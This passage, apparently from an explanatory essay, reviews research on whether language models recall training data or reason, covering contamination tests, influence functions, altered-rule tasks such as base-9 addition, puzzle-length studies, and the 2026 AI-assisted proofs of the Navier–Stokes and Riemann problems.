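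They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose equally on both halves, by about 20 percentage points. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates hardly helped. Scores on a different set of detective puzzles didn't improve, but this is weak evidence because the model was already scoring near chance there. The model improved on problems whose duplicates it had not seen, so it wasn't merely recalling answers. But what it learned seems to apply mainly to one family of problems, as a stored template would.

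Searching the training data by meaning finds matches that a string search misses. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared the output of SmolLM, a family of small open models, with the whole of its main training corpus. They divided each similarity score by the typical score of human-written text of the same kind and length. SmolLM's text was about as close to the training data as human writing was when it continued a human document, and closer when it wrote without a prompt. They also found that it drew on training passages over much longer stretches than string searches had suggested. The method still can't distinguish adapting a similar passage from reaching similar content independently.

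### Testing a model whose training data are secret

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so contamination tests check a model's behaviour for signs that it was trained on a particular set of test questions.

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a statistical version that uses the order of the questions. If the order in a published file is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically give that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If a tester compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, the chance that the published order gets the highest probability without exposure is 1 in 100. The test detects exposure to the file as a whole, so it misses questions that reached the training data one at a time or in different words.

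Another test hides one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asks the model to reproduce it word for word. Knowing the subject isn't enough to work out how the examiner phrased a wrong answer. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, gave this test to six models on 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced the missing option exactly 14.2% of the time. They also hid one word of each question, which the models restored 47.4% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar concluded that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation, counting any option in which the model recovered at least half of the wording.

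That figure is probably too high. The baseline for a hidden word assumes that every word in the vocabulary is equally likely, but predictive models are trained to fill such gaps from context. A model can also guess part of a missing option when the other options follow a pattern. Reddy and Karmakar's third test, which reworded 100 questions, provides stronger evidence. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the new version referred to key terms indirectly. But the indirect wording may have made some questions harder, and GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall.

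These tests can also miss exposure that affects performance. In the Arabic experiment, Abbas and colleagues knew that the models had seen the questions, but the hidden-option test gave a clear signal at higher exposure for only one of the four models. A test that looks for unusually confident predictions did no better than chance on MMLU. A test that does find exposure shows only that the model could have recalled an answer.

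### Estimating a document's influence

To learn whether a training document affected an output, one could remove it and train the model again. This costs far too much to repeat for every document. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise the average error over all $N$ documents, and let $f$ be the log-probability of the output under study. If document $x$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training, $f$ changes at the rate

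$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = \left.\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(x,\theta^*)$$

The last term, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(x,\theta^*)$, measures how much the model's error on $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. The minus sign moves the weights in the direction that reduces this error. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average error, so it measures how quickly the fit to all the data worsens as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse keeps the shift small in directions where the fit would worsen quickly. $\nabla f(\theta^*)$ converts the shift in the weights into a change in the output's log-probability. Removing the document corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$.

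For example, suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and its training "documents" are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with error $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ for each number $x$. The best weight is their mean, 3, and $H$ is 1. If $f$ is the weight itself, the influence of 6 is $6-3=3$, and the formula predicts that removing it will change the weight by $-3/4$. The true change is $-1$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is off by a quarter because one document in four is a large share of the data. With 1,000 documents, it would be off by 0.1%.

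The formula has more serious problems when applied to language models. It assumes that training reached a minimum, which rarely happens. It also uses the Hessian, which has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. Simpler methods leave the Hessian out and check only whether training on the document and training on the output would change the weights in similar directions.

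### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations.

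For most of the reasoning tasks, a document that influenced one question tended to influence others of the same type, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly depended on different documents from one another. Ruis and colleagues also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, compared with 7.4% and zero for the reasoning questions. For reasoning questions, the documents often contained a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope.

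Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on rare documents outside the sample of 5 million. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents with those answers did not rank near the top. They also tried similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning, and the shared influence mostly disappeared.

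This is good evidence against verbatim recall on these questions, but it doesn't distinguish between the other candidate processes. The slope formula, $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$, is a template with four slots that works for any two points with different x-coordinates, so for this task a stored template and a general procedure are the same thing. Showing that a document taught a model a method also doesn't show whether the model later applies all of it.

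*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) extended the approach to the worked examples used in a later stage of training. Difficult maths and code examples most influenced mathematical reasoning, while easy coding tasks most influenced coding.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further by retraining models to check the estimates. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five small models, each with about 67 million parameters. For each phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the relevant construction, about 2.5% of the training data. For every phenomenon and every model, retraining without these sentences reduced accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group, by a median of about 12 points. Removing sentences that shared vocabulary with the test reduced accuracy less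 than removing the influential ones.

The influential sentences met some of a construction's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random group. These models therefore learned a construction partly from related constructions, not only from examples of it. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered scores on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the sentences weren't just generally useful.

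### How accurate are the estimates?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training sentences that taught a model something specific. They trained pairs of small models, one on all the data and one without sentences of a given kind. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they knew which sentences had made the difference.

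On average, the methods ranked those sentences above others, but the results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences were of the right kind. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was only 30% in the largest model, although a simple search for shared words found the right sentences perfectly. For facts, it was at most 35%, and the top results for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France often mentioned only one of the two names.

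If influence functions often miss the sentences behind a fact, an answer's absence from the top 500 documents is weak evidence that it played no part. The difference between factual and reasoning questions still needs an explanation, though, and the finding that the same documents tend to influence questions of the same type doesn't depend on whether those documents contain the answers.

A stricter test is to remove random groups of training examples, retrain, and compare the actual changes in error with the predicted ones. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in a later stage of training, removing 1% of the examples each time. Existing methods predicted the changes no better than guessing. MAGIC, which calculates the influence exactly by working backwards through every training step, achieved a rank correlation of 0.97. Its predictions are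 for a model retrained with the same starting weights and data order, because changing either can alter the outcome even when the data stay the same.

Approximate methods can fail this test and still find useful evidence, because picking out a large group of important sentences is easier than predicting the small effect of a random group. MAGIC has to go through the whole training run again for every output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by measuring combinations of outputs together and estimating the individual influences from those. The paper tests this method on a language model with 92 million parameters, far smaller than the models people use.

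### Familiar text without a stored copy

A model that reproduces a long passage from its training data may not be recalling an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted passages that partly matched, the figure fell to about 1%.

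Many of the surviving completions came from near-copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with another model, found that memorised passages were often software licences and other standard text that circulates in slightly different versions. In other cases the model continued a pattern or counted upwards, as with the number lists in Prashanth and colleagues' study. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also taught models to complete chosen texts by training them on overlapping fragments, each too short to count as a match. The models had to join the fragments to produce the full text.

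The same familiar passage can therefore come from a near-copy, joined fragments or counting, and the new sentence about the raft can come from a simple splice. A tester can distinguish counting from recall by starting the list at a number where no training document starts.

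## Changing a task so that recall no longer helps

When a list starts at an unfamiliar number, the model still has to count, but it has nothing to copy. Many tests use this idea. Researchers take a task that a model does well, change its wording, its numbers or one of its rules, and compare the scores. If both versions are equally hard, a model that uses a general procedure should do about as well on each, while one that depends on familiar examples should do worse on the new version.

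Addition in base 9 is a simple case. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is 10, which means one nine and no units. To add 27 and 62, start with the units: 7 and 2 make nine, so write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 100. Converting to ordinary numbers confirms it:

$$27_9 + 62_9 = 25 + 56 = 81 = 100_9$$

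Working in base 10 out of habit gives 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9 because base 9 has no digit 9. A wrong answer can therefore be a clue to the process that produced it.

### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models the usual and altered versions of 11 tasks, stating the altered rule in the prompt. The models did much worse on most of the altered versions. For example, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a four-move chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, its accuracy fell to 53.6%; guessing would give 50%.

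A model might fail such a test because it has misread the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions that depend on the rule. GPT-4 always named the new starting squares of the chess pieces correctly, and when counting in base 9 it gave the correct next number 90% of the time. Misreading the rules therefore explains little of its difficulty with the changed tasks.

The results for two-digit addition show how much familiarity mattered:

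| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |

Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, and 9 and 11 are rare. Adding in base 9 is barely harder than adding in base 8, so the gap in GPT-4's performance between them suggests that it relied partly on examples from its training data.

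But GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. There are 72 two-digit numbers in base 9, which makes 5,184 possible sums, so the examples can't have supplied most of the answers. They probably helped the model use a method it already partly had. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

Later tests have used other rule changes. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models problems whose rules contradicted what they had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% in the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% in the smaller one. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) put open-ended "what if" questions to six leading models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were far from perfect. Such questions require a lot of background knowledge, so a poor answer doesn't show that a model fell back on familiar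 facts.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) changed the programming language instead. The best models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best score on the same problems in any of five obscure languages was 11.2%, even with full documentation in the prompt. GPT-5.4 achieved this score with up to five attempts and feedback on its errors. In these languages, no model solved a problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels.

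These languages are difficult by design as well as rare. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs use only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Many good Python programmers would struggle with them too. The types of error are more informative than the scores. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, at least 70% of GPT-5.4's programs were too malformed to run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, many programs ran but gave the wrong output. The model had usually recognised a suitable algorithm but mistranslated it, for instance by moving one place too far along Brainfuck's memory tape. Its knowledge of algorithms carried over to the new language better than its ability to write them in it.

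*Absurd World* (2026) describes a way to avoid confusing a task's unfamiliarity with its difficulty. The method changes the task's symbols, actions and rules separately while keeping its complexity constant, so a tester can see which change causes a failure.

### Changing names and numbers

A milder test keeps a problem's rules and changes only its names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 such versions of each of 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a popular test. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, although GPT-4o hardly changed. The researchers suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

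The drops are weaker evidence than they look. A model answers each original question only once, so a single lucky answer raises its score by a full point. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and took into account that versions of the same question are related. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new versions also contained somewhat larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops they reported are not significant under the assumptions of an earlier critique.

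Passing this test would rule out only verbatim recall, since a stored template also copes with new numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses added, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

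The mistake could come from a template that subtracts whatever the last clause mentions, or from a reasonable guess that the questioner had a purpose in mentioning the small kiwis. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested the second explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Apple hadn't released its questions, so Claude wrote new distracting clauses, and GPT-5.5 checked whether they were irrelevant. Across all 945 questions, accuracy dropped much as it had in 2024. On the 117 that passed the check, it dropped by at most two points, which could be chance.

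GPT-4o was among the models Apple tested, so its better score must come from the change in questions. A weakness of this check is that GPT-5.5 may have removed clauses that mislead language models but not people. Ambiguity is less likely to explain the models' errors on the altered riddles described earlier, because people did much better on them than the models did.

### Holding combinations out of training

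Researchers who control a model's training can include all the parts of a task but leave out one way of combining them. A model might learn about red squares and blue circles, then be tested on a red circle. Studdiford and Misra's test with "wug" worked this way, because the model had learned the new word and the verbs separately.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried something similar with longer problems. In one, a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and \$0.50 after that, so an hour costs \$31. An extra clause lowers the price to \$0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the cost

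$$10(0.60) + 15(0.50) + 35(0.30) = 24$$

A second extra clause gives a 25% discount on bills over \$10, which reduces the cost to \$18. The researchers trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. It became slightly better at new problems of that kind and worse at problems with two extra clauses, so it seems to have learned something specific to the form it was trained on. However, o1-preview scored 95.4% with one extra clause and 94.0% with two, without this training.

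In a 2023 study, Nouha Dziri and colleagues broke multi-step problems into chains of smaller calculations and looked for those chains in a model's training data. The full chain had appeared there much more often when the model was right than when it was wrong. We would expect this if the model were joining stored pieces.

### Puzzles that get longer

Outsiders can't keep anything out of a commercial model's training data, but they can make a problem longer than the examples the model is likely to have seen. The Tower of Hanoi is useful for this. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the procedure stays the same.

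*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple study, used this puzzle and three others to test models that write long chains of thought, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, though they had room for longer ones. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

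Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, so length alone did not explain the failures. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. They conclude that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

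*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the study had confused limits on output with limits on reasoning, that some of the puzzles were impossible, and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The second point is correct, because River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues later left out those puzzles but point out that most models already failed with three pairs.

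Output limits could explain only some of the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000. The prompt told the models to write out the full list of moves while thinking and again in the answer, which would have exceeded their limit of about 64,000 tokens. For eight disks, writing the solution twice takes only about 5,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

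Small slips are a better explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $m$ moves without a mistake is $p^m$:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that follows the right procedure and gets 99% of its moves right would usually solve five disks and almost never solve eight. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested whether small errors explain the failures by asking for the first moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disks' labels shuffled to rule out a memorised answer. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted a formula for accumulating small errors. Such errors would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since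 having the right procedure doesn't prevent them.

In reply to a related objection, Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they switched off random sampling. But a model can also make mistakes in its internal computation, and switching off sampling wouldn't remove those. The error rate also wasn't constant, which is a stronger reason to doubt that slips explain everything. Claude's first mistake came after move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve and at around move four in River Crossing.

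*LEAD* (2026) supplies the strategy and has the model write down the position after every move, so that two kinds of mistake can be told apart. If the recorded position is correct but the next move is wrong, the model has misapplied the strategy. If the move is right but the new position is wrong, it has lost track of the disks.

Apple's results are for models from early 2025. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck calls them "wrong" and attributes them to a quirk of older models' training. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem. The article gives no test results to support this, and Bubeck says it would be interesting to revisit the puzzles. His claim is plausible, though, because current models can solve open problems in mathematics, which takes many correct steps in a row.

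Solving longer puzzles wouldn't show which process a model uses. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, described what reasoning models do to Quanta Magazine as "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, newer models solve longer puzzles because they have more examples and better training signals, and they mostly haven't learned the algorithms.

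The standard Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a model recalls a solution or works it out, because the solution is famous and follows a regular pattern. Random start and finish positions would be better. With ten disks, each on any of three pegs, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ positions and about 3.5 billion pairs of start and finish. A model that solved nearly all of a random sample of these pairs would need a method that covers far more cases than its training examples could.

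### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also solve a new problem with a rule that happens to work only for that problem. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute studied this with visual analogy puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair changes into the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. Reasoning models did very well, but Quanta Magazine reports that they often did so by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

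A further puzzle can expose a shortcut. Suppose the largest shape disappears in every example and is always red. The rules "remove the largest shape" and "remove the red shape" then give the same answers on those examples. If the next grid has a large blue shape and a small red one, the model's answer shows which rule it followed.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that a model can do badly on a test despite having the relevant ability, or do well without having the ability that the test measures in people. For example, GPT-3 matched nine-year-olds on standard stories about characters with false beliefs, but small changes to the stories made language models do much worse.

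A model can also fail despite having the ability, just as people make grammatical mistakes when they are tired. Millière and Buckner warn that this explanation needs independent support, since otherwise it could be used to excuse any failure. For GPT-4, the worked examples in base 9 provide that support, because they raised its accuracy without revealing the answers. Checking Bubeck's statement about newer models will require a published rerun of the puzzles.

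### The most informative pattern of results

The best test would vary familiarity and length separately, across many versions of a task, and record the errors as well as the scores. The processes would then differ as follows:

| Process | Rarer rule, same number of steps | Same rule, more steps | Typical error on 27 + 62 in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template for the familiar rule | accuracy falls sharply | accuracy holds until the template runs out | 89, the base-10 answer |
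| Similarity to examples | accuracy falls as examples get rarer | accuracy falls where long examples are rare | the answer to a similar sum |
| General procedure with occasional slips | accuracy hardly changes | accuracy falls by a similar factor with each step | 80, from a missed carry |

The strongest evidence that a model uses a general procedure would be accuracy that depends on the number of steps but not on how common the rule is, with errors that look like slips. GPT-4's 2023 results didn't fit this pattern, because it did much better in base 8 than in base 9. With 16 worked examples the gap was much smaller, with 99.9% accuracy in base 8 against 88.4% in base 9.

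The versions also need to include cases where likely shortcuts give wrong answers, such as a river problem in which the boat is tied up. Otherwise a large collection of rules of thumb could produce the same pattern. Even then, it would be hard to tell one general procedure from another. A model could get 100 by adding 27 and 62 directly in base 9, or by converting them to 25 and 56 in base 10, adding those to get 81, and converting the result back.

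## New proofs, and the model's own account of how it found them

Proofs of open problems are stronger evidence that a model has produced something new than altered chess openings or longer puzzles, which may still resemble something it has seen. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written down. In 2026 AI settled several famous open problems, including the unit distance problem in May, a question about fluids in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

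### Problems without a published answer

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A three-by-three grid of points spaced one unit apart, for example, has 12 such pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than $n$, and an OpenAI model disproved this. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) notes that mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have been wrong.

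The September result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

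which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself doesn't converge. The hypothesis says that all its zeros have real part 1/2, apart from a known set at the negative even numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it after running several independent proof checkers. Almost everyone had already believed the hypothesis, so only the argument was new.

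If no earlier copy of these proofs existed, the model cannot have recalled them verbatim. It could have used known techniques in new ways, tried a great many ideas and checked each one, or introduced new concepts. A single proof might involve all three.

### How much a search could do

About 10,000 copies of OpenAI's model worked on Navier–Stokes at once for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Claude also searched widely in an earlier project, which raised the proportion of zeta zeros known to have real part 1/2 to at least 67.2%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check the work.

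A blind search on this scale would be unlikely to find a long proof. Suppose each step of a proof has ten options and trying one line of argument takes 1,000 tokens. Then 130 billion tokens allow 130 million attempts, which is enough to try every sequence of eight steps but not every sequence of nine. If each step could be checked before starting the next, a thousand-step proof would need at most 10,000 attempts. But a checker like Lean can confirm only that an intermediate result is true, not that it helps prove the theorem.

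Something therefore has to judge which ideas are promising. In the Navier–Stokes project, people did some of the judging. OpenAI's staff first gave the agents easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. When a group of agents solved the Euler problem, the staff moved others onto Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used the coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The model must have done the rest of the judging, whether by comparing ideas with successful arguments or by some more general method.

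Before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Daniel Litt expected models to settle some old conjectures by patiently working through existing ideas. Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt* records that he thought the Riemann hypothesis was different because it needed new ideas of a kind that models had shown no sign of producing. Someone has to understand the proof to tell whether it contains such ideas or the problem needed fewer of them than Litt thought.

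### What mathematicians found in the proofs

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's \$1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the Navier–Stokes proof relies heavily on a method already developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combined them into a solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but it required a force that was not smooth.

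The difficulty is that adding infinitely many smooth functions can produce a rough one. Every term of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\sin(4^k x)}{2^k}$$

is smooth, but the slope of the $k$th term reaches $2^k$, and the full sum has no well-defined slope anywhere. The missing step was to combine the layers so that the total force stayed smooth, and that is what the AI-assisted work achieved. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The proof is therefore a new use of a known technique, although making it work may have taken new ideas too.

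*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. Readers of the written proof may therefore not be following the argument that the computer checked.

Much less is known about the Riemann proof. Torres reports first impressions from two mathematicians. Filippo Nuccio said it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Terence Tao noted its use of the Langlands program, a large network of links between number theory and other fields. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz,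 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved.

The original proof was much longer than necessary. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 as many as the original. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had already guessed that most of the material was unnecessary.

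Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation has by constructing a function that is zero at all of them. If a polynomial of degree $D$ vanishes $m$ times over at each of $N$ points, then

$$mN \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

A larger $m$ gives a tighter limit. But vanishing several times over is defined using derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of operations called theta lifts in place of derivatives. Alpöge says that Claude proposed the chain's surprising length, about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over numbers up to $X$, or about a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million.

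This looks more like a new concept than anything mathematicians have described in the Navier–Stokes proof. It is hard to say how much of it is Claude's, since Alpöge chose the general approach and guided the work for months.

### Where the Navier–Stokes method came from

A model can't have recalled a proof that nobody wrote, but it may have learned from unpublished work on the same problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University raised this possibility about OpenAI's result. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex. In August they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. On September 1 OpenAI's staff heard rumours that two major problems had been solved, and started their own project.

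Buckmaster had put all the pair's drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account of asking OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He also found the choice of method suspicious, because hardly anyone else was trying to produce blowup with a smooth force, and he didn't think a model would arrive at that approach in a few days from the problem statement alone. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts and isn't accusing anyone.

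OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, or accessed any specific user data to solve the problem. It says the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result needs no outside force. Its account may also explain the smooth force, since two of the official problem's four versions ask for blowup with such a force, and OpenAI gave the versions to separate groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work.

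OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* cites a report that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI accepted that the two teams' proofs used similar methods.

How strongly this similarity suggests that the drafts played a part depends on how often the agents would have used this method without them. Suppose they would have used it 95% of the time if the drafts had influenced their training. If they would have used it 60% of the time anyway, from published work, then seeing the method multiplies the odds that the drafts played a part by $0.95/0.60 \approx 1.6$. If Buckmaster is right that they would rarely have found it, and the figure is 5% instead of 60%, the odds are multiplied by 19. The proof looks the same in both cases, so reading it more closely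 won't show which figure is right.

OpenAI could test this by retraining the model without the drafts and seeing how often it chose the method. Outsiders can't, because they have neither the model nor its training data. Users who opt out of training can't check what happens to their conversations. Notebookcheck reports a similar dispute involving another mathematician, Thom, who had switched off training on his chats in June, but the setting didn't cover what he had written earlier.

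### Approximate retrieval or reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati's hypothesis of "approximate retrieval" would explain the new proofs without assuming that models have a general method of reasoning. On this view, a model has absorbed a huge number of written examples of reasoning and produces text that resembles them. Its chain of thought adds words to the context that make a useful continuation more likely, much as people mumble to jog their memory. The model thereby combines pieces into a plausible proof, which can then be verified.

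Kambhampati gives several reasons for this view in the Quanta Magazine essay on AI reasoning. Models have improved most in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check and developers can reward correct ones. Ordinary software often guides a model and checks its output. Kambhampati also argues that, given how language models are trained, describing each step of their reasoning before giving a solution is much harder for them than guessing the solution.

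Bubeck says the model that solved the unit distance problem "is reasoning like a human would". When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean or another outside tool had verified the results along the way, he said that people don't use Lean when they reason, and that anyone could read the chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary of it, which two experts prepared using Codex. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought.

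If the model worked without outside checks, such checks can't explain its success on that problem. This is evidence against one of Kambhampati's explanations, but it doesn't refute approximate retrieval, which is also meant to cover models working alone. That hypothesis doesn't specify how different a new proof would have to be from earlier ones to count against it, which is a weakness. The pieces of a long proof must also fit together exactly. A process that can choose and adapt them well enough to prove a new theorem has to do more than find similar passages, and the more it does, the closer it comes to what Bubeck calls reasoning.

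Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than how they do it. Melanie Mitchell, whose work on visual puzzles appeared in the previous section, replies that models must get the right answer for the right reason if we are to trust them where nobody can easily check the result.

### Whether the written steps matter

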